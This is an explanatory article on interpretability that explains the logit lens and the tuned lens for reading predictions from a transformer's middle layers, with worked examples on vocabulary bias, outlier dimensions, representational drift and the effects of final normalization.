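# Late-layer bias of the logit lens and the tuned-lens correction

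## Reading word predictions from a transformer's middle layers

The logit lens estimates what a language model would predict if its computation stopped partway through. It passes the model's internal state after a middle layer straight to the model's output step, which produces a ranked list of possible next words. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in the post *interpreting GPT* (2020), and researchers have since used it to find the depth at which a model reaches its answer and to divide the model's layers into stages.

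The logit lens works poorly on early layers. Their readouts look like noise, and predictions seem to form late in the network, partly because training fits the output step only to the last layer's states. Two later methods are meant to correct for this. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens uses the average effect of a layer's state on the model's last states. Researchers disagree about how much of the information in the corrected readouts comes from the early layers and how much the corrections add.

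### From tokens to a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which nostalgebraist first tried the logit lens, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At every position in a text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers with the same structure. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. In the largest GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 numbers, and 48 layers then modify it in turn. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP), which works on each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector rather than replacing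 the vector.

The residual stream is the vector that all the layers read and add to, and its value after a given layer is that layer's hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far, so whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

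After the last layer, the model applies a final normalization (LayerNorm or RMSNorm), which scales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. It then multiplies the normalized vector by the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary token, to give every token a score called a logit. A token's logit is high when the normalized vector points in the direction of that token's row. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

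### The logit lens as a truncated sum

Because layers only add, the final state splits neatly into what is there at some depth and what comes later. Write $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $F_k$ for the update that layer $k$ computes. (Through attention, the update also depends on the states at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.) One layer does this:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_{\ell+1}(h_\ell)$$

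Repeating the step up to the last layer, $L$, gives

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})$$

The model's real output comes from normalizing this whole sum and multiplying by the unembedding $W_U$:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that the logit lens is what remains when the sum of later updates is set to zero:

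$$\text{LogitLens}_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The logit lens skips every layer after the one it is applied to, so it leaves out more of the model's computation at earlier layers. At the last layer, it gives exactly the model's output. It has no parameters of its own and needs no training, which is a large part of its appeal.

*PatchLens* (2026), a tool for non-experts, presents the result as the prediction the model would make if it had to stop at that layer. This is a fair description, but the model continues through later layers. These may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and they may use information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

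Elhage and colleagues show that a model with no layers between its embedding and unembedding can at best learn which token tends to follow which, so that "Obama" scores highly after "Barack". In GPT-2, however, OpenAI used the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, so applying the lens to its raw embeddings returns something close to the input token itself.

### Measuring how close a readout is

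Printed guesses are suggestive, but comparing layers or lenses takes a number. Three measures come up throughout this literature.

KL divergence compares two whole probability distributions. With $p$ for the model's final distribution and $q$ for the lens's distribution at some layer, it is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and the result is in bits. Suppose the final output gives "tea" and "coffee" a probability of 1/2 each, while the lens gives them 1/8 and 7/8. The divergence is ½ log₂ 4 + ½ log₂ (4/7), or about 0.60 bits. It is zero only when the distributions match. It is not a true distance, though: swapping the two distributions in this example gives 0.46 bits. Implementations differ as well. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) stores only the top 256 tokens at each layer and assigns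 a tiny fixed probability to any that are missing, so its values are not directly comparable with ones computed over a full vocabulary.

Perplexity measures how well a lens predicts the text. At each position, the surprise in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the lens gives to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise. If the lens gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 at two positions, the surprises are 1 and 3 bits, the average is 2, and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a blind choice among four equally likely tokens. A middle layer can have a high perplexity because the lens decodes it poorly or because the text is hard to predict, so the full model's perplexity is the natural baseline. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports a perplexity of 31.79 for the complete GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text.

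Hit@k is cruder and easier to picture. It is the share of positions at which the model's final token is among the lens's top k tokens. If the final token ranks 1st, 3rd, 12th and 400th in the lens's list at four positions, Hit@1 is 25%, Hit@10 is 50% and Hit@100 is 75%. Some papers use similar names for different measures. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) uses Precision@k, which checks whether the readout's top token is among the model's final top k. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports a hit@100 for the names of particular entities, whether or not the model goes on to output them. With vocabularies of 128,256 tokens or more, even the top 100 tokens are less than 0.1% of the vocabulary.

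### What the 2020 post found in GPT-2

nostalgebraist ran the lens on the largest GPT-2 as it processed part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, and printed the top guess at each layer and position. The recipe differed slightly from the formula above: it took normalized states but left out the normalization's learned gains.

The guesses converged on the model's final output with depth, whether or not that output was correct. In some very early layers they were nonsense. Shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, came next, followed by better ones, although nostalgebraist noted that some of these phases could be missing. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the guess was "oreceptor" in earlier layers and "oregressive", which is correct, in later ones. After "model with 175", an early guess was "million" and the final one was a comma, where the real text has "billion".

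By the middle layers, the set of likely next tokens had usually narrowed a great deal. The model's eventual top token might not yet rank first, but it had often risen close to the top of the 50,257-token vocabulary.

The early layers' readouts almost never resembled the input, although one might expect a gradual shift from input to output across the network. Some looked like simple guesses about the next token, while others, such as "Garland", resembled nothing in particular. Measured by KL divergence from the final output, the state after a single layer was already closer to the output, 47 layers away, than to the input. It then approached the output smoothly over the remaining layers.

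From this, nostalgebraist inferred that GPT-2 works mostly in "predictive space", immediately converting each input into a guess about the next token and then refining that guess. The post also suggested why the logit lens works. Each layer only adds to its input, so keeping the state's coordinates is easier than changing them. Training also penalized large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones. Both would tend to keep the same coordinate system across all layers. This explanation is plausible, but the post did not test it.

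The claim about the inputs weakened almost immediately. Commenters suggested measuring KL divergence from the input instead of the output, and on that measure the jump after the first layer was far smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or low thousands, much better than chance. One commenter thought a jump was to be expected, since an embedding is a prediction from a single word and the first layer adds hundreds of words of context. The pattern also does not hold for every model, as Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M the lens's top guess is often the input token in more than half of the layers.

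### Two readings of an empty early layer

Suppose the lens gives noise at layer 5 and the right answer at layer 20. The information may be absent at layer 5 until the layers in between compute it, or it may already be there in a form that the output step cannot read.

A toy example shows why the lens alone cannot tell us when a model works out its answer. Suppose two models each have a residual stream with three coordinates. The unembedding reads the score for "tea" from the first coordinate and the score for "coffee" from the second, and it ignores the third. In model A, layer 5 works out that the answer is tea and writes a 4 into the third coordinate, which layer 20 copies into the first. In model B, the third coordinate stays empty, and layer 20 both works out the answer and writes it into the first. For both models, the lens gives tea and coffee even odds through layer 19 and predicts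 "tea" from layer 20 on.

Real models could easily behave like model A. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the others free for layers to pass information to one another. The encoding can also change with depth, which is called representational drift. nostalgebraist's post had already described an extreme case, in which every layer first rotates the vector. Such a network would lose no information but would still be unreadable through the lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) write in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the logit lens assumes all layers use the same coordinates.

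Deciding between the two readings requires a second tool, usually a probe, which is a small classifier trained to recover some fact from the hidden states. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, did this for 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding a task-specific vector to the residual stream made the model produce correct answers, yet the logit lens could not find those answers at any layer of the unmodified model. A small neural network trained as a probe recovered the answer in five of the ten. In the other five, none of the methods Nadaf tried could find it. Both readings may therefore be right, but for different tasks.

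Probes can also mislead, because a trained classifier can supply information that the state lacks. On a task about the colors of objects, some of Nadaf's probes put the right answer in their top ten more than 82% of the time, but a control task showed that they did so by exploiting which colors were common.

Comparing the logit lens with a probe also requires that both measure the same thing. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about film clips, some of which contained a false detail. For one model, OmniVinci, the logit lens never gave the correct option a probability above 0.007, while a probe detected false visual details with 84.4% accuracy. This gap is not clear evidence of hidden information, because the probe detected the false detail while the lens measured the probability of the answer. A classifier given only the wording of the questions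 also reached 73.4%. The lens result is suspect for another reason. OmniVinci answered 75.4% of the ordinary visual questions correctly, so the near-zero reading on those questions reflects the measurement and not a missing answer.

If we divide a network into stages, the meaning of a boundary depends on which reading we choose. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, for example, defines a "settling layer" as the first layer where the lens's top token matches the final one and keeps matching it in every later layer. In the toy example, this is layer 20 for both models. Model B computes the answer there, while model A had the answer 15 layers earlier, and layer 20 only moves it to where the output step can read it.

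The choice of lens can reverse a finding. Belrose and colleagues measured how many layers Pythia 12B needed before its top prediction stopped changing, and compared this with how late in training the model learned each example. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. Examples that took longer to learn tended to need more layers under the tuned lens but fewer under the logit lens, even though both lenses read the same hidden states. The gap was smaller on some other tasks, and on 3 of the 11 tasks the logit lens gave the higher correlation.

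## Why the final unembedding misreads early layers

Training fits the unembedding to final hidden states, and nothing forces earlier states to resemble them. Belrose and colleagues identify three mismatches. Later layers add a constant vector that earlier states lack, some layers have a few very large coordinates that other layers lack, and the way states encode information changes with depth. Any of these can make the logit lens misread information already present in an early state.

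### The missing constant

A network's later layers can learn to add roughly the same vector to the hidden state for every text, and the unembedding can come to depend on that vector. The logit lens applies the unembedding to an early state before the vector has been added, so it can misread that state. Leaving out the later layers' updates does little harm if they instead cancel out over many texts.

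A model with two coordinates, two tokens and no final normalization shows the effect. Token X has the unembedding vector (1, 0) and token Y has (0, 1), so a state's first coordinate is the logit of X and its second is the logit of Y. Two texts produce the mid-depth states (1, 2) and (1, 4), and the later layers add (2, 0) to both.

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-depth state | (1, 2) | (1, 4) |
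| Lens's top token | Y | Y |
| Lens's probability for X | 27% | 5% |
| Final state | (3, 2) | (3, 4) |
| Model's top token | X | Y |
| Model's probability for X | 73% | 27% |

The state at mid-depth already distinguishes the two texts. Y leads X by 1 in the first and by 3 in the second, and the correct dividing line is a lead of 2. The later layers do exactly the same thing to both texts, so they cannot be what separates them. Because the lens puts the dividing line at 0, it gives Y for both texts, which makes it look as if the later layers work out that the first one calls for X.

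Comparisons between texts are more reliable than single readings. A constant shifts every state equally, so Y's lead is 2 points larger in the second text than in the first, both at mid-depth and at the end. This may help explain why swapping the logit lens for a tuned lens made little difference in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which scores a positive answer label against a negative one on yes/no questions. However, that check covered only 100 test prompts and a single random seed.

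A similar problem arises when researchers delete a direction from the hidden state to test whether the model's output depends on it. Setting the component along that direction to zero can severely degrade the output even if the component carries no information about the text, because the network's later computation depends on its usual value. Belrose and colleagues therefore replace the component with its average.

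In at least one large model, the tuned lens differs from the logit lens in early layers by little more than a fixed vector. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues removed this learned offset from a tuned lens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its readouts up to about layer 33 became almost identical to the logit lens's. This result does not measure how much information the early states contain about the next token.

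### A few enormous coordinates

In many transformers, a few coordinates of the hidden state take values far larger than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called them rogue dimensions and found that they respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the hidden states of tokens in first position pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99. For tokens in other positions, the average was 0.623.

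These coordinates are a problem for the lens because many of them have extreme values only at middle depths. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these values through several Llama and Qwen models and found the same pattern in each. One or two early layers write the values into the stream, where they stay until layers near the end cancel them by writing matching values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the feed-forward part of layer 7 adds the values, and the feed-forward parts of layers 35 and 36 cancel them. The layers in between typically contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to the affected coordinates.

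The model's own output step therefore never has to deal with these values, but the logit lens meets them in most of the layers where anyone would want to use it. Suppose one coordinate has the value 100 and some token's unembedding row has 0.05 in that place. The coordinate adds 5 to that token's logit, which multiplies its odds by about 150, whatever the text says. (The final normalization would rescale all of this.)

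This distortion does not affect most positions, because the extreme values that Sun and colleagues traced occur at only a few tokens. Milder outliers are more widespread. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest coordinate accounts for about 9% of the total variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. The top five together account for about 19%.

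Models can also depend heavily on a few coordinates. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, disrupted models of the BERT family by disabling a few outlier dimensions, which changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters. The effect varied in the four other models they tried, including GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues infer that this sensitivity may also make the lens's perplexity too high, if an early state lacks an outlier that the unembedding depends on or has one that never occurs in final states.

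### Encodings that drift with depth

Even without outliers, hidden states at different depths are organized differently. One way to measure this is to compare covariance matrices. A layer's covariance matrix records, for every pair of coordinates, how closely the two rise and fall together across texts. If two layers encode the same things in the same way, their matrices should look alike. Belrose and colleagues compared every pair of layers in Pythia 12B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, using this measure of similarity between matrices $A$ and $B$:

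$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} B_{ij}^2}}$$

The value is 1 when one matrix is a scaled copy of the other, so a change in the overall size of the states does not count as a difference.

With all coordinates included, two outlier dimensions that enter at layer 4 dominated the comparison. Consider three made-up layers, each with three uncorrelated coordinates, the first of which is the outlier. The variances are 0, 1 and 0 in layer A, 100, 1 and 0 in layer B, and 100, 0 and 1 in layer C. Layers A and B differ only in the outlier, so their similarity is 0.01 with it and 1 without it. The similarity of layers B and C falls from 0.9999 to 0 when the outlier is removed, because they have nothing else in common. A raw comparison therefore shows a sudden break where the outliers enter and hides later changes.

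After removing the two dimensions, Belrose and colleagues found that the covariances in Pythia 12B drifted smoothly from layer to layer, becoming less alike the further apart two layers were. They also report that the covariance often changes sharply at the final layer, which is particularly bad for the logit lens.

Drift can cause lens errors that adding a constant cannot fix. With the same two tokens as before, the mid-depth states for two texts might be (1, −3) and (3, −1). The lens predicts X for both, with a lead of 4. The later layers then rotate each state by 90 degrees, taking $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$. The final states are (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the model outputs X for the first text and Y for the second.

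The mid-depth states again hold everything needed to tell the texts apart, but this time adding a constant cannot help, because X leads Y by the same amount in both states and any constant shifts both leads equally. The later layers add (2, 4) in one case and (−2, 4) in the other, an average of (0, 4). Adding this average at mid-depth gives (1, 1) and (3, 3), a tie between X and Y for both texts. Recovering the answer requires a matrix that mixes the coordinates, such as one that rotates the states back. The tuned lens therefore has both a matrix and an offset. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) attributes the logit lens's failure at middle layers to a rotated basis alone, which leaves out the constant.

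Covariance is indirect evidence of drift in the encoding, because layers also add new information, which changes the covariance even if the old information is still encoded the same way. Belrose and colleagues tested decoding more directly by applying the correction trained for one layer to another and measuring how much worse it did. Performance dropped more when the two layers' covariances were less alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and the size of the drop. So the drift seems to matter for reading out predictions, at least in Pythia 12B.

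Part of the sharp change at the last layer may come from a push toward common words. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) searched the last layer of eight open models for outliers, which they defined as coordinates that take extreme values on at least half of all inputs. They found between 4 and 36 per model, out of several thousand coordinates, and most of these were not outliers in earlier layers. In Pythia 12B, setting the 36 outliers to zero cut next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When they kept only those 36 and set the rest to zero, the model predicted 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" in 15,272 of 50,000 cases.

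Five of the eight models behaved this way, while OPT 13B, Gemma 9B and Stable LM 12B deviated in different ways. Macocco and colleagues did not test the logit lens, but if much of the push toward common words comes at the very end, a lens applied earlier should give those words too little weight. The shortfall would be partial, because the final normalization's learned values seem to supply some of the push, and the logit lens applies that normalization.

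### Vocabulary bias

To measure this kind of error, Belrose and colleagues average over all texts. Let $\bar p(v)$ be the probability that the model's final output gives to token $v$, averaged over every position in a large dataset, and let $\bar q_\ell(v)$ be the same average for the lens at layer $\ell$. The vocabulary bias of the lens at that layer is

$$D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q_\ell) = \sum_v \bar p(v)\,\log_2\frac{\bar p(v)}{\bar q_\ell(v)}$$

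In the first two-token example, the model gives X an average probability of 50%, while the lens gives it about 16%. The vocabulary bias is 0.45 bits.

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the vocabulary bias of the logit lens was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers and disappeared only at the very end of the network. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens, on average, about one-sixteenth of the probability that the model's final output gives them. This average is a geometric mean that gives more weight to the tokens the model predicts most. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure, although one model is 75 times the size of the other. The overall token frequencies of these two models are therefore much closer to each other than the lens's are to those of GPT-Neo's final output. However, GPT-Neo is one of the families on which the lens does worst,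 so 4 to 5 bits is a poor guess for an arbitrary model.

The direction of the logit lens's error fits the idea that late layers push predictions toward common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) sorts each layer's top guesses by token frequency. In early layers, the logit lens's top guesses mostly fall outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens, while the tuned lens's are mostly frequent tokens. The paper gives a simpler explanation for the logit lens result. Tens of thousands of tokens lie outside the top 1,000, so a roughly random guess will usually be one of them. Both explanations could be true.

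A lens can have low vocabulary bias and still predict poorly in individual contexts, because the measure only compares the lens's average output with the model's. For example, a lens that always returned the model's average output, regardless of the text, would have a bias of exactly zero.

### Are the readouts beliefs?

nostalgebraist's original post presented the lens as a view of what GPT "believes" after each step. Belrose and colleagues object that a biased readout cannot be a series of rational beliefs, because a rational belief should not change in a predictable direction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain but knows that tomorrow's forecast will be 50% on average. The forecaster already has reason to say 50% today. Anyone who knows about the gap can keep betting on rain at today's odds and expect to profit.

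A bettor who knows only which tokens the lens underrates can make the same bet against it. In the first two-token example, the bettor could buy tickets that pay $1 if the next token is X, priced at the lens's probability for X. The tickets cost 27 cents for the first text and 5 cents for the second. If the model's final probabilities are accurate, X comes up 73% and 27% of the time, and the bettor makes an average profit of 34 cents per ticket.

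This shows that the hidden state supports a better estimate than the lens's readout, but it shows much less about the model. Later layers do not read the state through the unembedding, so the bad odds have no effect inside the network. The state (1, 2) is a good record of the evidence if the next layers always add (2, 0). Training optimizes the model's final output, which does not require the middle layers to be calibrated for a decoder that the model never uses there.

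The argument also depends on the final output being well calibrated, because real text determines the outcome of the bets. A lens that always returns the model's average output passes the test without representing beliefs at all. Even a lens whose output depends on the text could give a token too much probability in computer code and too little, by the same amount, in novels. It would show no bias on average, but a bettor who can recognize code would still profit.

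*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a paper on why telling a model what not to say can backfire, uses the logit lens to track the probability of a target word through 28 layers. The probability stays near zero in layers 0 to 21, and the paper concludes that the model has not yet "decided" on any token. But the curve would look the same if the state already favored the word and the lens left out a constant that later layers add.

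The paper also finds that successes and failures separate only in the last layers, and infers that the instruction takes effect in layers 22 to 27. This may be right, but probabilities near zero can hide large differences. Log-odds of −12 and −10 correspond to probabilities of 0.0006% and 0.0045%, which look identical on a plot even though the odds differ by a factor of seven. Plotting the logits would better test whether the two groups are the same in the early layers.

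### Where the lens failed, and the 2021 repair

The lens's reputation for unreliability comes mostly from models released in 2021 and 2022. In May 2021, nostalgebraist tried it on a range of models with up to 2.7 billion parameters and found that it extracted nothing useful from the GPT-Neo family. The same notebook offered a modified lens that keeps the last layer:

$$W_U\,\text{norm}\big(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big)$$

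This version runs only the last layer on the state after layer $\ell$, then decodes the result. It should help if the last layer adds the missing constant or converts the state into a form that the unembedding can decode. In the first two-token example, it would fix the readout completely if the last layer added (2, 0), but would have no effect if an earlier layer did. The last layer was also never trained on this kind of state, so its output may be poor.

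nostalgebraist reported that the change helped dramatically with some models. For GPT-Neo, Belrose and colleagues found it only partly successful. On a passage from a well-known machine learning abstract, the modified lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32. They also kept the last layer when they measured the vocabulary bias of 4 to 5 bits, so the repair leaves a large bias in place.

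The logit lens fails in a different way on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and Meta's OPT 125M, where it often returns the input token. In BLOOM 560M, it gives that token a very high probability at many layers and positions. This is arguably more misleading than noise, since it looks like a confident prediction that the token will repeat. It probably means that the hidden state still resembles the input embedding, but the lens displays that resemblance in the same form as a prediction of the next token.

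### What predicts failure

The logit lens is poorly suited to some architectures because it relies on the hidden state being a running sum. This holds when each layer normalizes its input and adds its result to an unnormalized stream. A few models normalize after the addition instead, so every layer rescales what came before. Belrose and colleagues left OPT 350M out of their evaluation for this reason. Nearly all recent models normalize the input, though, so this explains few of the lens's failures.

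Weight tying, which means using the same matrix as both embedding and unembedding, is a more interesting candidate. We might expect it to help, since inputs and outputs then share one set of coordinates. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found signs of the opposite. They took three pairs of tied and untied models, trained tuned-lens translators for each, and measured how far the translated readouts remained from the model's final output. At the input layer, the approximate KL divergences were:

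| Tied model | Bits | Untied model | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 9.2 | OLMo-1B-0724 | 7.0 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 17 | Pythia-2.8B | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | Qwen3-8B | 12 |

The gaps narrowed with depth, and in the second and third pairs the curves started to converge around layer 10.

Lopardo and colleagues trace the difference to how tied models learn. The training signal reaches the unembedding directly but has to pass back through every layer to reach the embedding. When both are the same matrix, most of the signal comes from the output side, which supplied about 70% of it in the first 1,000 training steps of a tied OLMo-1B. The shared matrix ends up more similar to an untied model's unembedding (an average cosine similarity of 0.719 after linear alignment) than to its embedding (0.525). The first layers therefore start from vectors that training has shaped mainly for predicting the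 next token.

An intervention weakly supports this account. When the researchers multiplied the input side's signal by five, the matrix became slightly more like an untied embedding (from 0.216 to 0.222) and slightly less like an untied unembedding (from 0.384 to 0.369).

The two largest gaps in the table may partly reflect slower learning by the translators for tied models, since all translators got the same number of training steps. A readout that gave every token the same probability would differ from the final output by at most the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 15.6 bits for GPT-Neo's 50,257 tokens and about 17.2 bits for Qwen3's roughly 152,000. The trained translators for the tied models did worse than this, which suggests that they needed more training.

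The OLMo pair does not have this problem, but its two models learned from different versions of the training data. The Qwen models differ in size, and each comparison rests on a single training run. Lopardo and colleagues also caution that later layers may make up for the mismatch. Because they used the tuned lens throughout, their results are only indirect evidence about the logit lens.

GPT-2 is a clear counterexample to any simple rule about tying, because it uses tied weights and is the model on which the logit lens first worked. It also rules out large outliers as a sufficient cause of the lens failing. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) reports an average variance of 619 for the main outlier dimension in GPT-2, compared with 33 in Pythia 160M and about 12 to 13 in two other small Pythia models. These figures are not adjusted for the overall size of each model's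 states, but they give little reason to expect the lens to work more easily on GPT-2.

Chance may also affect how well the logit lens works. The Pythia models share an architecture, training data and code, and differ mainly in size, yet the logit lens's perplexity varied more across them than the tuned lens's did. These shared features are therefore not enough to predict how well the logit lens will work on a given model.

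Among current open models, tying depends largely on size. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 as untied. In the Qwen3 family, models with up to 4 billion parameters are tied, and those with 8 billion or more are untied. If tying does make early layers harder to read, it most affects the small models that academic researchers often study.

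Direct evidence about the logit lens in current models is patchy, but the lens still reads late layers better than early ones. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports Hit@3 for two models that process speech. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it reaches 40% in the middle layers and climbs toward 100% from layer 21. In Kimi-Audio, it is zero until layer 19 and then rises steeply. The paper presents this as evidence that the deep layers form the features needed for prediction, but a late change of encoding would produce the same curves.

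Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question that it answers in two steps, first "Mars" and then "red". The logit lens showed both words in the upper layers but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. Some researchers now avoid the early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses the lens only on the last ten layers and treats its readouts as a sign of what one can decode there, without drawing causal conclusions.

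Newer papers still rely on the 2023 results. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026) bases its case against the logit lens on the covariance drift, token bias and model failures that Belrose and colleagues reported. None of those measurements covers a model released since then. Checking a new model for vocabulary bias takes little compute, because it requires no training, only the average outputs of the lens and the model.

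## What the final normalization does to a mid-depth state

The two-token example of the missing constant left out the final normalization, which the logit lens applies to every state it decodes. This normalization divides each state by its own size, so the result no longer shows how small an early state was. It also multiplies each coordinate by a gain that training fitted to the last layer, and in an earlier state these gains can amplify or suppress the wrong coordinates.

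GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. For a state $x$ with $d$ coordinates, it computes

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the state's own coordinates, $\gamma$ holds the learned gains, and $\beta$ is a learned constant vector called the shift. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, and the tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the shift:

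$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2+\epsilon}}$$

Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

### Size disappears, direction remains

Multiplying a state by 100 doesn't change the output of the final normalization, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, so the states (1, 2) and (0.01, 0.02) give the same readout. A small early state therefore reaches the unembedding at the same scale as a large final one, and weak evidence about the next token can look like a confident prediction.

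Removing a state's size probably loses little information, because states at the same layer tend to have similar sizes. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports tightly clustered sizes in seven Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Like the lens, each of the model's own layers normalizes its input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that what a layer computes therefore depends far more on the state's direction than on its size.

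### The two-token example, normalized

Take RMSNorm with every gain set to 1. For the first text, the mid-depth state is (1, 2), and its root mean square is √((1 + 4)/2), or 1.58. Dividing by this gives (0.63, 1.26), so Y leads X by 0.63. The probability of Y is then 1/(1 + e^−0.63), or 0.65. The same steps give the other rows:

| | State | Root mean square | Normalized state | Y's lead | Probability of Y |
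|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text, mid-depth | (1, 2) | 1.58 | (0.63, 1.26) | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Second text, mid-depth | (1, 4) | 2.92 | (0.34, 1.37) | 1.03 | 0.74 |
| First text, final | (3, 2) | 2.55 | (1.18, 0.78) | −0.39 | 0.40 |
| Second text, final | (3, 4) | 3.54 | (0.85, 1.13) | 0.28 | 0.57 |

On average, the lens gives Y a probability of 0.695 and X 0.305, while the model gives them 0.487 and 0.513. The vocabulary bias is

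$$0.487\log_2\frac{0.487}{0.695} + 0.513\log_2\frac{0.513}{0.305} \approx 0.135 \text{ bits}$$

Without normalization it was 0.45 bits. Normalization has moved all four probabilities closer to one half, which brings the averages closer together. The lens still picks Y for both texts and is no better at telling them apart.

Normalization makes comparisons between texts less reliable. Without it, Y's lead was 2 points larger in the second text than in the first at both depths. With it, that difference is about 0.4 at mid-depth and 0.7 at the end, although the later layers add (2, 0) in both texts. With normalization, the effect of an update on the logits depends on the size of the state it is added to.

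LayerNorm would be useless in this example because it makes the two vectors identical. Subtracting the mean turns (1, 2) into (−0.5, 0.5) and (1, 4) into (−1.5, 1.5), and dividing by the size then turns both into (−1, 1). Losing the mean and the size matters much less with thousands of coordinates.

### What the early state contributes

The model normalizes the finished sum, so on the way to the output it divides the early state by the size of the final state. With RMSNorm (and ignoring $\epsilon$), the logits split into two parts:

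$$\text{logits} = W_U\Big(\gamma\odot\frac{h_\ell}{\text{RMS}(h_L)}\Big) + W_U\Big(\gamma\odot\frac{h_L-h_\ell}{\text{RMS}(h_L)}\Big)$$

For the first text, the early state contributes (1, 2)/2.55, a lead of 0.39 for Y. The later layers contribute (2, 0)/2.55, a lead of 0.78 for X, which leaves X ahead by 0.39. The lens shows Y ahead by 0.63, about 1.6 times the lead that the early state contributes.

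Removing the early state gives a third estimate of its effect, because removal also changes the size of the sum. Without (1, 2), the final state would be (2, 0), which normalizes to (1.41, 0). X's lead would rise from 0.39 to 1.41, so by this measure the early state shifted the lead 1.02 points toward Y. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which normalization shrinks all the other components when one grows and amplifies those that remain when one disappears.

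The difference can be large in real models. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared every GPT-2 Small attention head's contribution at the final state's scale with the effect of removing that head, using 1,000 text sequences. The two differed by an average of 49% of the removal effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%).

Dividing by the early state's own size is the right way to find what the model would output if it stopped at that layer, but finding how much of the final logit the early layers supplied requires dividing by the final state's size.

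### Gains from the wrong layer

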